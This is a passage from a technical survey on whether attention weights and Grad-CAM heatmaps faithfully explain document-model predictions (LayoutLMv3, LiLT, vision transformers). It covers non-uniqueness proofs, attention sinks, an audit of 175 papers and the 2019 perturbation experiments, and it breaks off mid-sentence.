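The left-hand condition is $d$ equations, one for each number in a value vector, and the right-hand condition adds another, giving $d+1$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. When $n$ is larger than $d+1$, these equations always have nonzero solutions, with at least $n-d-1$ independent directions of change. The new weights must also be positive, and they are after a small enough step in any of these directions, because softmax makes all the original weights greater than zero.

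The weights from the first example, 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, can illustrate this. If each value is a single number, then $d = 1$ and three tokens are enough.

| | [CLS] | "Proof" | "Let" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Original weights | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Alternative A | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 1.58 |
| Alternative B | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 1.58 |

Document models are well within the range where the proof applies. The base version of LayoutLMv3 has 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers (*Text Role Classification in Scientific Charts Using Multimodal Transformers*, 2024), which makes 64 numbers per head. With 512 text tokens and 196 image patches, there are 708 weights and 65 equations, so the weights can vary in at least 643 independent directions. Even a page with almost no words has 196 patches, which leaves at least 131 directions. In LiLT, the text heads have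 64 numbers and the layout heads have 16, and both streams use the same attention weights after fine-tuning. This leaves at least 431 directions on 512 tokens. A text-only model with heads of 64 numbers usually avoids the problem on paragraphs of up to 65 tokens.

The weights can vary less than these counts suggest, because they must stay positive. In the example, "Proof" can have any weight between 0.58 and 0.79, and its weight is always the largest. Outside that range, the weight of "Let" or [CLS] would fall below zero. When one token has nearly all the weight, most alternatives involve only tiny changes. A large change is possible only if the values of other tokens can be mixed to give nearly the same vector as that token's value. This could easily happen with a word that appears twice on the page, or with neighbouring white patches.

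Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) give a stronger reply in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. They object that Brunner and colleagues treated the weights as free numbers, although a head has to compute them from queries and keys. If each key has 64 numbers, the table of scores before softmax has a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a combination of at most 64 basic rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. All of these needed a score table of higher rank, so the head could not have produced them.

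Random sampling cannot rule out a rare alternative that the head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider attention weights prone to non-uniqueness. But a simple count supports their objection. With the keys and values fixed, a head can change one token's weights only by changing that token's query. The query has 64 numbers, and keeping the output fixed imposes 64 equations, so the weights generally cannot vary gradually while the output stays the same. The position terms that LayoutLMv3 adds to its scores do not affect this count, since the page fixes them.

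The proof therefore gives little reason to think that the model could just as well have produced a different picture, but it does show that part of the picture may make no difference to the head's output. Brunner and colleagues suggest removing that part and call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia text, effective attention matched the raw weights less closely as the input grew longer. It also lacked the peak on [SEP] that the raw weights have in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

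Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention with a similar correction that also keeps the weights summing to 1. In the example, it turns all three sets of weights into the same set, roughly 0.04, 0.62 and 0.33, so each output has a single set of corrected weights. They hold that the corrected weights can always be read as shares, but this fails in simple cases. With the same three values, the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33, and a share of −0.15 has no obvious meaning.

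Naim and Asher argue more convincingly that some non-uniqueness is harmless. A film review may contain several passages that are each enough to show the critic liked the film, so a large weight on any one of them leads to the same label. Similarly, either the opening word "Proof" or the small square at the end can be enough to identify a proof.

### Attention sinks and blank patches

[SEP] is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the weight without being informative about the input. Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head must assign them to some tokens even when none has anything relevant to contribute. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT uses [SEP] in such cases, and the token's short value vectors support this explanation.

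*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in image models. The attention maps of several vision transformers had isolated bright spots, often on empty background. In DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, the spots came from about 2% of the patch tokens, whose final vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches looked very much like their neighbours, so the model could discard their content without losing much information.

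Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the unusual tokens contained. The classifier found the patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an unusual one. The unusual tokens held more information about the whole image. On a collection of aircraft photographs, the classifier identified the type of aircraft 79.1% of the time from one unusual token, compared with 17.1% from one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became smoother.

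A heavy line to [SEP] transfers little information, but a blank patch with a bright spot may transfer a great deal of information that came from elsewhere in the image.

Most document pages are largely white. LayoutLMv3 divides a page into 14 by 14 patches, and on an A4 page with 25-millimetre margins, all 52 patches along the edge are blank apart from page numbers and headers. The model therefore has many redundant patches, and an attention picture could show high attention in the margin because the model stores information there. A researcher might instead suspect a bug, or a shortcut such as a scanner mark. Covering the patch with white would not help distinguish these explanations, because the patch is already white.

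This is a prediction, since Darcet and colleagues ran their tests on photographs and similar images, and it may not hold for LayoutLMv3. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 models had the unusual tokens, and the base version of LayoutLMv3 is much smaller than those three. However, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them at the base size, so size alone does not determine whether a model has them. LayoutLMv3 also receives text tokens and special markers, which could serve the same purpose as the blank patches.

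Later work offers ways to check. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model and compares their similarity scores with those of the remaining tokens. The comparison is necessary because every model has a longest 2%. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors. This requires no retraining, so someone could try it on an already trained document model. The paper also connects the long vectors in vision transformers with the attention sinks of language models. A generative vision-language model that combines the two kinds of network could have both.

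Leem and Seo give another explanation for bright spots on plain background. Patches with similar pixels get high scores for each other, and softmax exaggerates the highest scores. When they draw their maps, they replace softmax with a function that exaggerates less, which leaves the model's prediction unchanged. If they are right, a bright spot in the margin of a page may reflect little more than white patches resembling each other.

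### Word and position in one vector

Document models add a problem that ordinary text models have in a milder form. *ReLayout* (2024) writes out the input to such a model: the vector for token $n$ is the sum

$$e_n = e_n^{\text{t}} + e_n^{\text{o}} + e_n^{\text{b}}$$

of one vector for the word, one for its place in the reading order and one for the box around it on the page. *LayoutLM* (2019), the first model of the LayoutLM family, already combined word and box in this way, and LayoutLMv3 likewise adds box vectors to its text vectors, as *PrIeD-KIE* (2023) describes.

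The query and the key are both computed from such sums. Leaving aside normalisation and constant terms, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the first layer is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(e_i^{\text{t}} + e_i^{\text{o}} + e_i^{\text{b}})\,M\,(e_j^{\text{t}} + e_j^{\text{o}} + e_j^{\text{b}})^{\top}$$

where $M$ combines the query and key matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives nine terms. One compares word with word, another compares box with box, and others compare the word of one token with the box of the other. Softmax receives only their total, so a weight between "Total" and "42.00" is ambiguous even without the position terms that LayoutLMv2 adds to the score.

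Someone with access to the model could compute the nine terms separately in the first layer. This is much harder in later layers, because the feed-forward networks transform the sum as a whole and their output no longer splits neatly into a word part and a box part. Norm-based analysis does not solve this, because the value vectors it uses come from the same sum. Rollout does not solve it because it follows whole tokens.

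Pretraining makes the problem worse. *LayoutLM* hides some words but keeps their boxes, and trains the model to predict the missing words. The model therefore learns what kind of word to expect at a given place, such as a number at the right end of a line on a receipt. The box can then partly substitute for the word, and an attention weight doesn't show whether it did.

LayoutLMv3 treats image patches as separate tokens, so its attention weights do distinguish between patches and text tokens, although information mixes between the two from the first layer on. Saifullah and colleagues therefore use attention scores only for inputs that have separate tokens, which are text and image for LayoutLMv3 and text and layout for LiLT.

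For LiLT, however, the separation is only apparent. In the fine-tuned model of Wang and colleagues, the layout stream uses the same summed score as the text stream:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij}^{\,\text{text}} = \tilde{s}_{ij}^{\,\text{layout}} = s_{ij}^{\,\text{text}} + s_{ij}^{\,\text{layout}}$$

The weight on a word then always equals the weight on its box. A picture of the two scores before they are added would be more informative, but it would cleanly separate the two streams only in the first layer. In later layers, each stream's vectors depend on weights computed from both streams.

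Finding out whether a document model relies on the word "Total" or on the position of its bounding box requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

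## Mathematical analysis: what Grad-CAM computes, and an audit of its use on transformers

Unlike an attention picture, a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the label it is meant to explain. However, the method averages the gradients, sets negative values to zero, then rescales and enlarges the result to colour the page, and it loses information at every step. Applying it to transformers raises a more basic problem, because the formula needs feature maps, which transformers don't have.

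### What averaging the gradient loses

Suppose a CNN feature map responds to bold type and has only two cells, one at the start of a paragraph and one in the middle. The paragraph has a bold heading at the start and a longer bold phrase in the middle. Bold type at the start raises the score for the class "proof", while bold type in the middle lowers it.

| | Start | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 4 |
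| Gradient of the "proof" score | 2 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient (0.5) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Activation × the cell's own gradient | 2 | −4 |

Grad-CAM gives its strongest colour to the middle cell, which counts against the label.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose the calculation in the last row. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies position by position:

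$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

They prove that this is correct for a CNN that ends in a single linear layer. Such a network multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get its score. The gradient for a cell is that weight, so the products in the formula are the same ones the network adds up. In the example, if the constant is zero and there are no other maps, the score is 2 − 4 = −2. The Grad-CAM values add up to 2.5, which has the wrong sign.

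Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight, so a map can enter the picture only as a scaled copy of itself or of its negative. The picture therefore cannot show that a feature counts for the label in one place and against it in another. This is a serious restriction for documents, where a bold "Theorem 3" at the head of a paragraph means something different from the same text in the middle of a sentence.

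Draelos and Carin measured the difference on 1,449 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, using two networks they had altered so that the two methods could disagree. For each kind of object, they computed the average L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the network used. For one network, the distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. If the maps ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, nine completely wrong cells would produce a distance of 3. HiResCAM scored zero throughout, which follows from the proof rather than the experiment, because the HiResCAM map defines the locations used in these networks.

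They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had made which. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers picked the Grad-CAM map as more focused and 13% picked the HiResCAM map. So the less faithful map usually looked more plausible, and a researcher who chose by eye would tend to pick it.

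### When the objection does not apply

In many CNNs the last feature maps go through average pooling, which replaces each map by its mean, and then through one linear layer. If $u_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$ for class $c$, then, up to a constant,

$$y^c = \sum_k u_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{u_k^c}{Z}$$

The gradient is the same in every cell of a map, so averaging it changes nothing. Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical pictures in this case, and they list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, three common families of CNN, as examples.

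The averaging objection probably doesn't apply to the theorem-and-proof classifier either. Mishra and colleagues used average pooling in their image model, so their heatmaps avoid the problem if a single linear layer follows the pooling and the heatmaps come from the last convolutional layer. They don't say which layer they used for the heatmaps, so the second condition is an assumption, though the last convolutional layer is the usual choice.

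The pooling also bears on one of the four readings of the red "Proof," that the model relies on the word's position. With average pooling, the final layer must give a feature the same weight wherever it occurs, so earlier filters would have to supply the position, for example by responding to a word with blank space on its left. Position may well be useful for this task. When Mishra and colleagues trained a small EfficientNet without pooling, its mean F1 was 46.00, compared with 39.66 for the same network with average pooling. But the network without pooling also had 6.9 million parameters instead of 4.0 million, which could explain the gap equally well.

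Neither method has a guarantee for CNNs that end in several fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin recommend HiResCAM only for the last convolutional layer of a network with one linear layer after it. Even the phrase "locations the model used" overstates the guarantee, which applies to cells of the last feature map. Each cell depends on a region of the page much larger than the square it colours, so the activation of a red cell over "Proof" could come from the white space beside the word.

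### What the ReLU and the rescaling hide

In the two-cell example, the ReLU turns the HiResCAM values 2 and −4 into 2 and 0, so the bold phrase in the middle gets the same colour as blank paper. The picture doesn't show whether the model ignored the phrase or the phrase nearly changed the label. Auditors are often more interested in the second case, which would stay visible if the map used one colour for support and another for opposition.

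Rescaling then stretches whatever remains to the range from 0 to 1. Wall and colleagues give the usual formula:

$$L'_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

Subtracting the minimum always leaves the weakest cell with no colour, even if it supports the class. Grad-CAM's values of 0.5 and 2 become 0 and 1, while the HiResCAM values become 1 and 0, so the two pictures are opposites.

Dividing by the range removes the units, so a page with cell values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 looks the same as a page with 20, 10 and 0. Readers therefore can't tell from two heatmaps which page had more evidence for its label, unless the author used one scale for both and printed it. The heatmap also doesn't show the sign of the score. In the example, the "proof" score is −2, and both methods still produce a fully red cell.

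Another choice is which score to differentiate. Selvaraju and colleagues used the class score before the final softmax, but some later work uses the probability after softmax, and the two can give different heatmaps. Suppose a bold heading raises the scores for "theorem" and "proof" equally, in a model that has already ruled out basic text. The gradient of the raw "proof" score is positive, so the heading gets colour. The gradient of the "proof" probability is close to zero, because the heading does not help to decide between the two remaining labels. Both maps are reasonable, but only the second shows what supports "proof" over the alternatives, and a caption that says only "Grad-CAM" does not tell the reader which score was used.

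### How much of a page one cell covers

CNNs commonly shrink each side of the image by a factor of 32 by the last feature maps, so a page image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a map of 7 by 7 cells. If the page has 50 lines of twelve words, each cell covers about seven lines and a seventh of the width, or roughly twelve words, and more if the page has margins. Such a map cannot show that the model relies on one word, however it is processed. A vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid, or about three words per cell.

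Enlarging the map makes this harder to notice. The smooth transitions between cells produce a round patch that is brightest at the middle of the cell, and when that point falls on the word "Total", the result looks more precise than it is. If the word moved two lines down within the same cell, the bright centre would stay where it was unless the cell values changed.

The single-paragraph pictures of Mishra and colleagues work better. If their network also shrinks the picture by a factor of 32, a picture of 400 by 1400 pixels gives a map of about 13 by 44 cells. A line of twelve words filling the width would have nearly four cells per word, enough to separate "Proof" from its neighbours.

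For full pages, one remedy is to use an earlier layer, where the maps are larger, but this gives up the guarantee, which even HiResCAM has only at the last convolutional layer. Enlarging the input is safer in this respect, but it takes more computation, and the model usually has to be trained at the larger size.

### Choosing a feature map in a transformer

LayoutLMv3, DiT and most vision-language models process the page image with a transformer, so what Grad-CAM means for transformers matters for a large share of current document models. A CNN has a stack of maps, called channels, while a transformer has a table with one row per token and one column per feature. To apply the Grad-CAM formula to a transformer, one has to choose a table, treat its columns as channels, drop the rows for tokens that are not image patches, and arrange the remaining rows in a grid.

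Wall and colleagues go through one transformer block and find six tables that could serve.

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| Normalised input | Token vectors just before the attention step |
| Attention weights | The shares after softmax, without the values |
| Head output | The values, mixed according to the weights |
| Normalised middle | Token vectors just before the feed-forward network |
| Feed-forward output | What the feed-forward network adds |
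| Block output | The sum that goes on to the next block |

The popular code library pytorch-grad-cam uses the block's normalised input. Wall and colleagues say that this input precedes the mixing of patches, but that is true only within the block, since earlier blocks have already mixed the vectors that enter later ones.

The next choice is the source of the gradient. Let $F_{i,k}$ be feature $k$ of token $i$, with [CLS] as token 1 and image patches as tokens 2 to $N$. The weight for feature $k$ can be the average gradient over the patches, or the gradient at [CLS] alone:

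$$\tilde w_k = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{i,k}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat w_k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{1,k}}$$

Either way, the value for patch $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k w_k F_{i,k}\big)$.

In the last block, this choice can leave the map blank or nearly blank. The classifier gets only the final [CLS] vector, so changing the final patch vectors cannot change the score. Their gradients are therefore zero, and so are the averaged weights. LayoutLMv3 would have the same problem when it labels words, because the classifier gets the final vectors of the words and not those of the image patches.

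Using the [CLS] gradient brings the colours back, but they are hard to interpret because the final patch vectors still have no effect on the score. A patch is bright when its vector points in a direction that would raise the score if the [CLS] vector moved slightly that way. Brightness therefore measures resemblance to that direction, not the patch's contribution to the answer.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf got around the blank map by using the attention weights of [CLS] in the last layer. They described this as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM, but it is a practical fix that they did not derive from any principle. Wall and colleagues examine their work on explaining transformers.

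Tables that belong to separate heads need one more decision. The ReLU can come after adding up the heads or before:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h m_i^{(h)}\Big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\big(m_i^{(h)}\big)$$

where $m_i^{(h)}$ is the weighted sum for patch $i$ in head $h$. Suppose two heads give 3 and −2 for a patch on the letterhead, and 1 and 1 for a patch on the signature. The left-hand formula gives 1 for the letterhead and 2 for the signature. The right-hand formula gives 3 and 2, so the brighter patch is now the letterhead.

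### Over a hundred maps of one dog

Wall and colleagues plotted the results for a single photograph of a terrier, which ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, had classified correctly. For each layer, they made twelve maps by combining six tables with each of two gradient sources, and added the raw attention weights as a thirteenth. The model's 12 layers therefore gave 156 maps, not counting the choice of ReLU order. Some maps highlight the dog, some highlight its surroundings, and some look almost like a negative of the dog. The middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer.

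The risk of choosing a layer because its heatmap looks plausible is therefore greater than with a CNN. Someone who gets a blank map from the last layer and tries earlier layers until the heatmap "works" is doing this without noticing.

The choice also matters for faithfulness, at least on photographs. Leem and Seo tested several methods on one vision transformer by recording the model's confidence as they removed pixels, first starting with the pixels each method ranked least important and then starting with those it ranked most important. The score is the area between the two confidence curves, so higher is better. Their Grad-CAM baseline scored 0.07, raw attention scored 0.19 and their own gradient method scored 0.37. Grad-CAM and their method both combine gradients with internal activations, so gradient heatmaps of the same transformer can be nearly useless or fairly good by this measure.

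Their variant avoids the choice of layer by adding up all layers and heads. If $s_{1i}$ is the score between [CLS] and patch $i$ before softmax and $\alpha_{1i}$ is the weight after it, the value for the patch is

$$L_i^c = \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} \sigma(s_{1i}) \; \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \alpha_{1i}}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first factor uses the sigmoid and the second uses softmax, which is inconsistent. Leem and Seo defend the mismatch by assuming that the slopes of the two functions have a ratio close to 1. This looks wrong. With 197 tokens, the average attention weight is about 0.005, and a patch with that weight and a score of zero has a ratio of about 0.02. A patch with ten times the weight has a ratio of about 0.6. The method's good result in the pixel test is better evidence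 for it than the derivation is.

### Heatmaps for questions about a page

When a model answers a question about a page, the heatmap also depends on the words of the question. Some vision-language models connect the text to the image through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text tokens and the keys and values come from the image patches. The attention weights form a table with a row for each text token and a column for each patch. This is one of the few tables in the block that can be mapped back onto the page, because everything the block computes afterwards has a row for each token but no separate entries for the patches.

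A question like "What is the total?" therefore has a separate map for each word. Plug-and-Play VQA, a question-answering system in the survey by Wall and colleagues, merges them as follows:

$$\mathrm{rel}(i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\Big(0, \frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}}\Big)\, \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

Here $\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$ is the weight of word $j$ on patch $i$ in head $h$, and $s$ is a score for how well the text matches the image. The formula multiplies every weight by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does with activations, and leaves out the averaging that defines Grad-CAM. It also treats all words alike, so the map for "the" counts as much as the map for "total".

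Wall and colleagues illustrate the effect with BLIP, a vision-language model, and the caption "A dog on a white bed". The maps changed with the word and the layer. In later layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or vanished, because those words no longer affected the score.

Many newer models have no cross-attention and instead apply ordinary self-attention to one sequence containing the image tokens and the question. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) adapted the method of Leem and Seo to four open models of this kind and had them answer questions about charts. Charts resemble documents in that the answer usually depends on small text and its position.

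A written answer has no single class score, so Dong and Crisan constructed one. They defined the sequence as the image tokens and the question tokens, took the highest score the model gave to any next token at each position, and added up these maxima. Only the last position predicts the beginning of the answer, and the rest of the sum comes from predictions that are not part of it. A heatmap built on this total is therefore at best loosely connected to the answer.

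One of Dong and Crisan's examples fits this concern. When asked which city's metro has the most stations, the model ChartGemma answered "Beijing", but the map was strongest on Shanghai, the correct answer. They conclude that the model found the right region and went wrong afterwards. That may be true, but the highlighted region may instead have had little to do with the answer, and we can't tell which from the map.

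Their maps also varied with the layer. For a question about Samsung's market share, the map for the word "approximate" highlighted the width of the pie chart in layer 9 but not in layer 11, and by layer 13 the focus had moved to Samsung's slice. They mostly used softmax, partly because it "provided better localization", whereas the sigmoid added noise on charts. They added the layers instead of multiplying them because the sums showed more interesting features. These are sensible ways to explore a model, but they select for maps that look right. Dong and Crisan say that interpreting the results can be "more of an art than a science".

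### The audit of 175 papers

To find out how authors handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers published since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They restricted the results to three publicly accessible sources: the open-access collection of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*. This left about 550 candidates. Of these, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer, and Wall and colleagues read them all.

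| What the paper offered as the basis for its heatmaps | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| A justification of its own, or a method for transformers that it explicitly followed | 26 | 15% |
| A citation of such a method, without saying that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a code library | 17 | 10% |
| No citation | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 specified their own method and 13 followed an existing one, with eight of them using the method from the vision-language model ALBEF. That method takes cross-attention weights from the third layer and averages them over heads and words. So at least 13 different procedures share one name, and some are incomplete. In a paper on lung nodules, the published formula sums over the patches, which leaves a list of features with no positions. The paper does not explain in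 detail how this list became a heatmap.

The heatmaps in the 101 papers in the first row may still come from well-defined code that the papers don't fully describe, as Wall and colleagues acknowledge. Many may even come from the same library with the same default, which would make them more comparable than the citations suggest, but a reader has no way to know whether they do.

In 135 of the 175 papers, Grad-CAM served only as an illustration, so the main results do not depend on the heatmaps. Another 23 used the maps inside a method, for example to propose regions for a later step, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. In these 40 papers, an unclear procedure can affect the results.

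The audit covers only a sample of papers, and a different set of venues could give different shares. Medical journals, where heatmaps often support claims about safety, are largely missing. The audit counts several related methods as "Grad-CAM" and includes hybrids with convolutional layers under "vision transformer", though only 10 papers used a hybrid. Many descriptions were vague, so sorting the papers took judgement. None of the figures is specific to document models.

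More importantly, Wall and colleagues did not test whether the heatmaps were faithful. The terrier pictures show that the choices matter, but not which choices are better. We also can't judge a map's accuracy by how completely a paper describes its procedure.

### What a paper has to report

Wall and colleagues ask authors to specify the procedure or to cite a work that does. Citing the original Grad-CAM paper is not enough for a transformer, and neither is a link to a code library unless the relevant settings are stated. Adapted to document models, and with the steps that also matter for CNNs, their requirements come to this:

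1. The layer, and the exact table or feature map within it.
2. The score that the gradient starts from, including whether it comes before or after softmax. For a written answer, this means which tokens of the answer count.
3. The source of the weights: the patches, [CLS] or each entry's own gradient.
4. The treatment of tokens that are not image patches, such as [CLS] and the words.
5. The way of combining heads, layers and words of the question, and whether the ReLU comes before or after.
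6. The size of the grid before enlargement, the method of enlargement and the scale of the colours.

A caption can state all of this. For a LayoutLMv3 model that sorts pages by type, it might read: "Output of block 9; gradient of the 'invoice' score before softmax, averaged over the 196 image patches; [CLS] and text tokens dropped; weighted sum over 768 features, then ReLU; 14 by 14 grid, enlarged bilinearly; colours scaled to each page's minimum and maximum."

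## Experiments that alter or remove attention weights

The mathematical analysis gives several reasons why a large attention weight might have little effect, but it does not show how often this happens in trained models. Researchers can measure how often by changing the weights in a trained network and checking whether the output changes. Three papers did this in 2019, and people who use attention as an explanation still cite the dispute between them.

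Most networks in the dispute are simpler than a document transformer. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions, produces one vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$ and adds them up:

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The last layer computes the label from $z$ alone. Each text has only one set of weights, so nobody has to choose a layer or a head, and the weights directly affect $z$. These conditions should favour attention as an explanation.

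### Other weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights for two properties they expected of a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They tested whether the attention weights agreed with two other measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes one word and records how much the output changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

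| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

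(Ranges cover the two labels.) On film reviews, attention and gradients rank roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The last column is for a network without the LSTM, in which each word's vector depends only on that word. Agreement is much higher, although the attention layer works in the same way. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement by mixing words before the attention layer weights them. Brunner and colleagues later measured similar mixing in BERT.

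Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and arbitrary differences in how they are ranked could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was much higher on nearly every task. They also concede that attention might still identify the few most important words correctly. That would be a significant exception, because those are the words a reader notices in a picture.

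For the second property, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in output. The model scored one negative film review 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive, and the review's attention picture highlighted "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of 0.006. The change was just as small for many other texts in which one word had a large weight.

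They then searched for the most different weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to 0.69. In the film review, the search found weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01.

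The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where changing the attention weights did change the model's output, probably because a few words in the notes are reliable signs of the disease. "Proof" at the start of a paragraph is a similar kind of word, so attention could be more informative for such paragraphs than for most texts.

### Removing the largest weight

Working independently at about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether attention identifies the important vectors entering the attention layer, not whether it identifies the important words.

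Their main models combine words into sentences and then sentences into a document, with attention at both steps. At the second step they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the classifier again. For comparison, they did the same with another weight chosen at random.

| Task | Label changes without the largest weight | Label changes without a random weight |
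|---|---|---|
| Yahoo question topics | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb ratings | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon ratings | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp ratings | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the largest weight therefore changes the label two to five times as often as removing a random one, which is evidence in favour of attention. But in at least 85% of documents, the label stays the same without the largest weight. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since several sentences of a question may each show that it is about sport. They still found the result surprising, because these models usually spread attention weight over ten sentences or fewer.

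A little algebra suggests another reason. Let $z'$ be the weighted average that remains after removing item $i$ and rescaling. The original average was $z = \alpha_i h_i + (1-\alpha_i)z'$, so

$$z' - z = \alpha_i\,(z' - h_i)$$

The effect of removing an item is its weight multiplied by the distance between its vector and the average of the rest, so removing an item with a large weight can have little effect even when its vector is long. If all the vectors are similar, neither removing an item nor shuffling the weights has much effect. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite evidence that this happens. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTM vectors are highly similar to each other. When they trained networks to keep the vectors distinct, removing the items with the largest weights changed the label more easily.

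Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the label changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the items with the largest weights first should change the label after few removals. This order often needed fewer removals than a random one, but ranking items by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight did better. In every model with an encoder (a network that mixes neighbouring items before the attention layer), the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

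The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because a gradient with respect to the attention weights roughly predicts the effect of removing one. The objection to the attention ranking still holds, because it depends only on whether removing a smaller set of items would have changed the label, however that set is found.

The amount of mixing also made a large difference here. When the encoder could combine a word only with its two neighbours on either side, the label changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, the label changed after far fewer still, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient, or better.

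### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, because it was done separately for each text and nobody had shown that one set of network parameters could produce all the alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues later raised a similar objection to the proof of non-uniqueness. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the two-label tasks.

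The simplest test in "Attention is not not Explanation" is to train the network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but by less than 0.01 on the two news tasks. The paper then drops the news tasks, because shuffling weights that the network doesn't need cannot reveal much about attention in general.

This test takes little enough compute that anyone who publishes an attention picture could run it on a small model. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) applies it to attention models for brain signals, where fixing the weights changed average performance by at most 0.36 points. The learned weights were already almost equal, and their entropy (a measure of how evenly the weight is spread) was more than 99.8% of the maximum. A picture of these weights could still look full of structure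 if its colour scale ran from the smallest weight to the largest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same network eight times from different random starts. The attention weights hardly varied on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Because ordinary training runs differed this much, the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients look less remarkable. The comparison of XYLayoutLM with its predecessor did not include this check.

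They then trained networks to produce alternative weights for all texts at once. If $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original, training minimised

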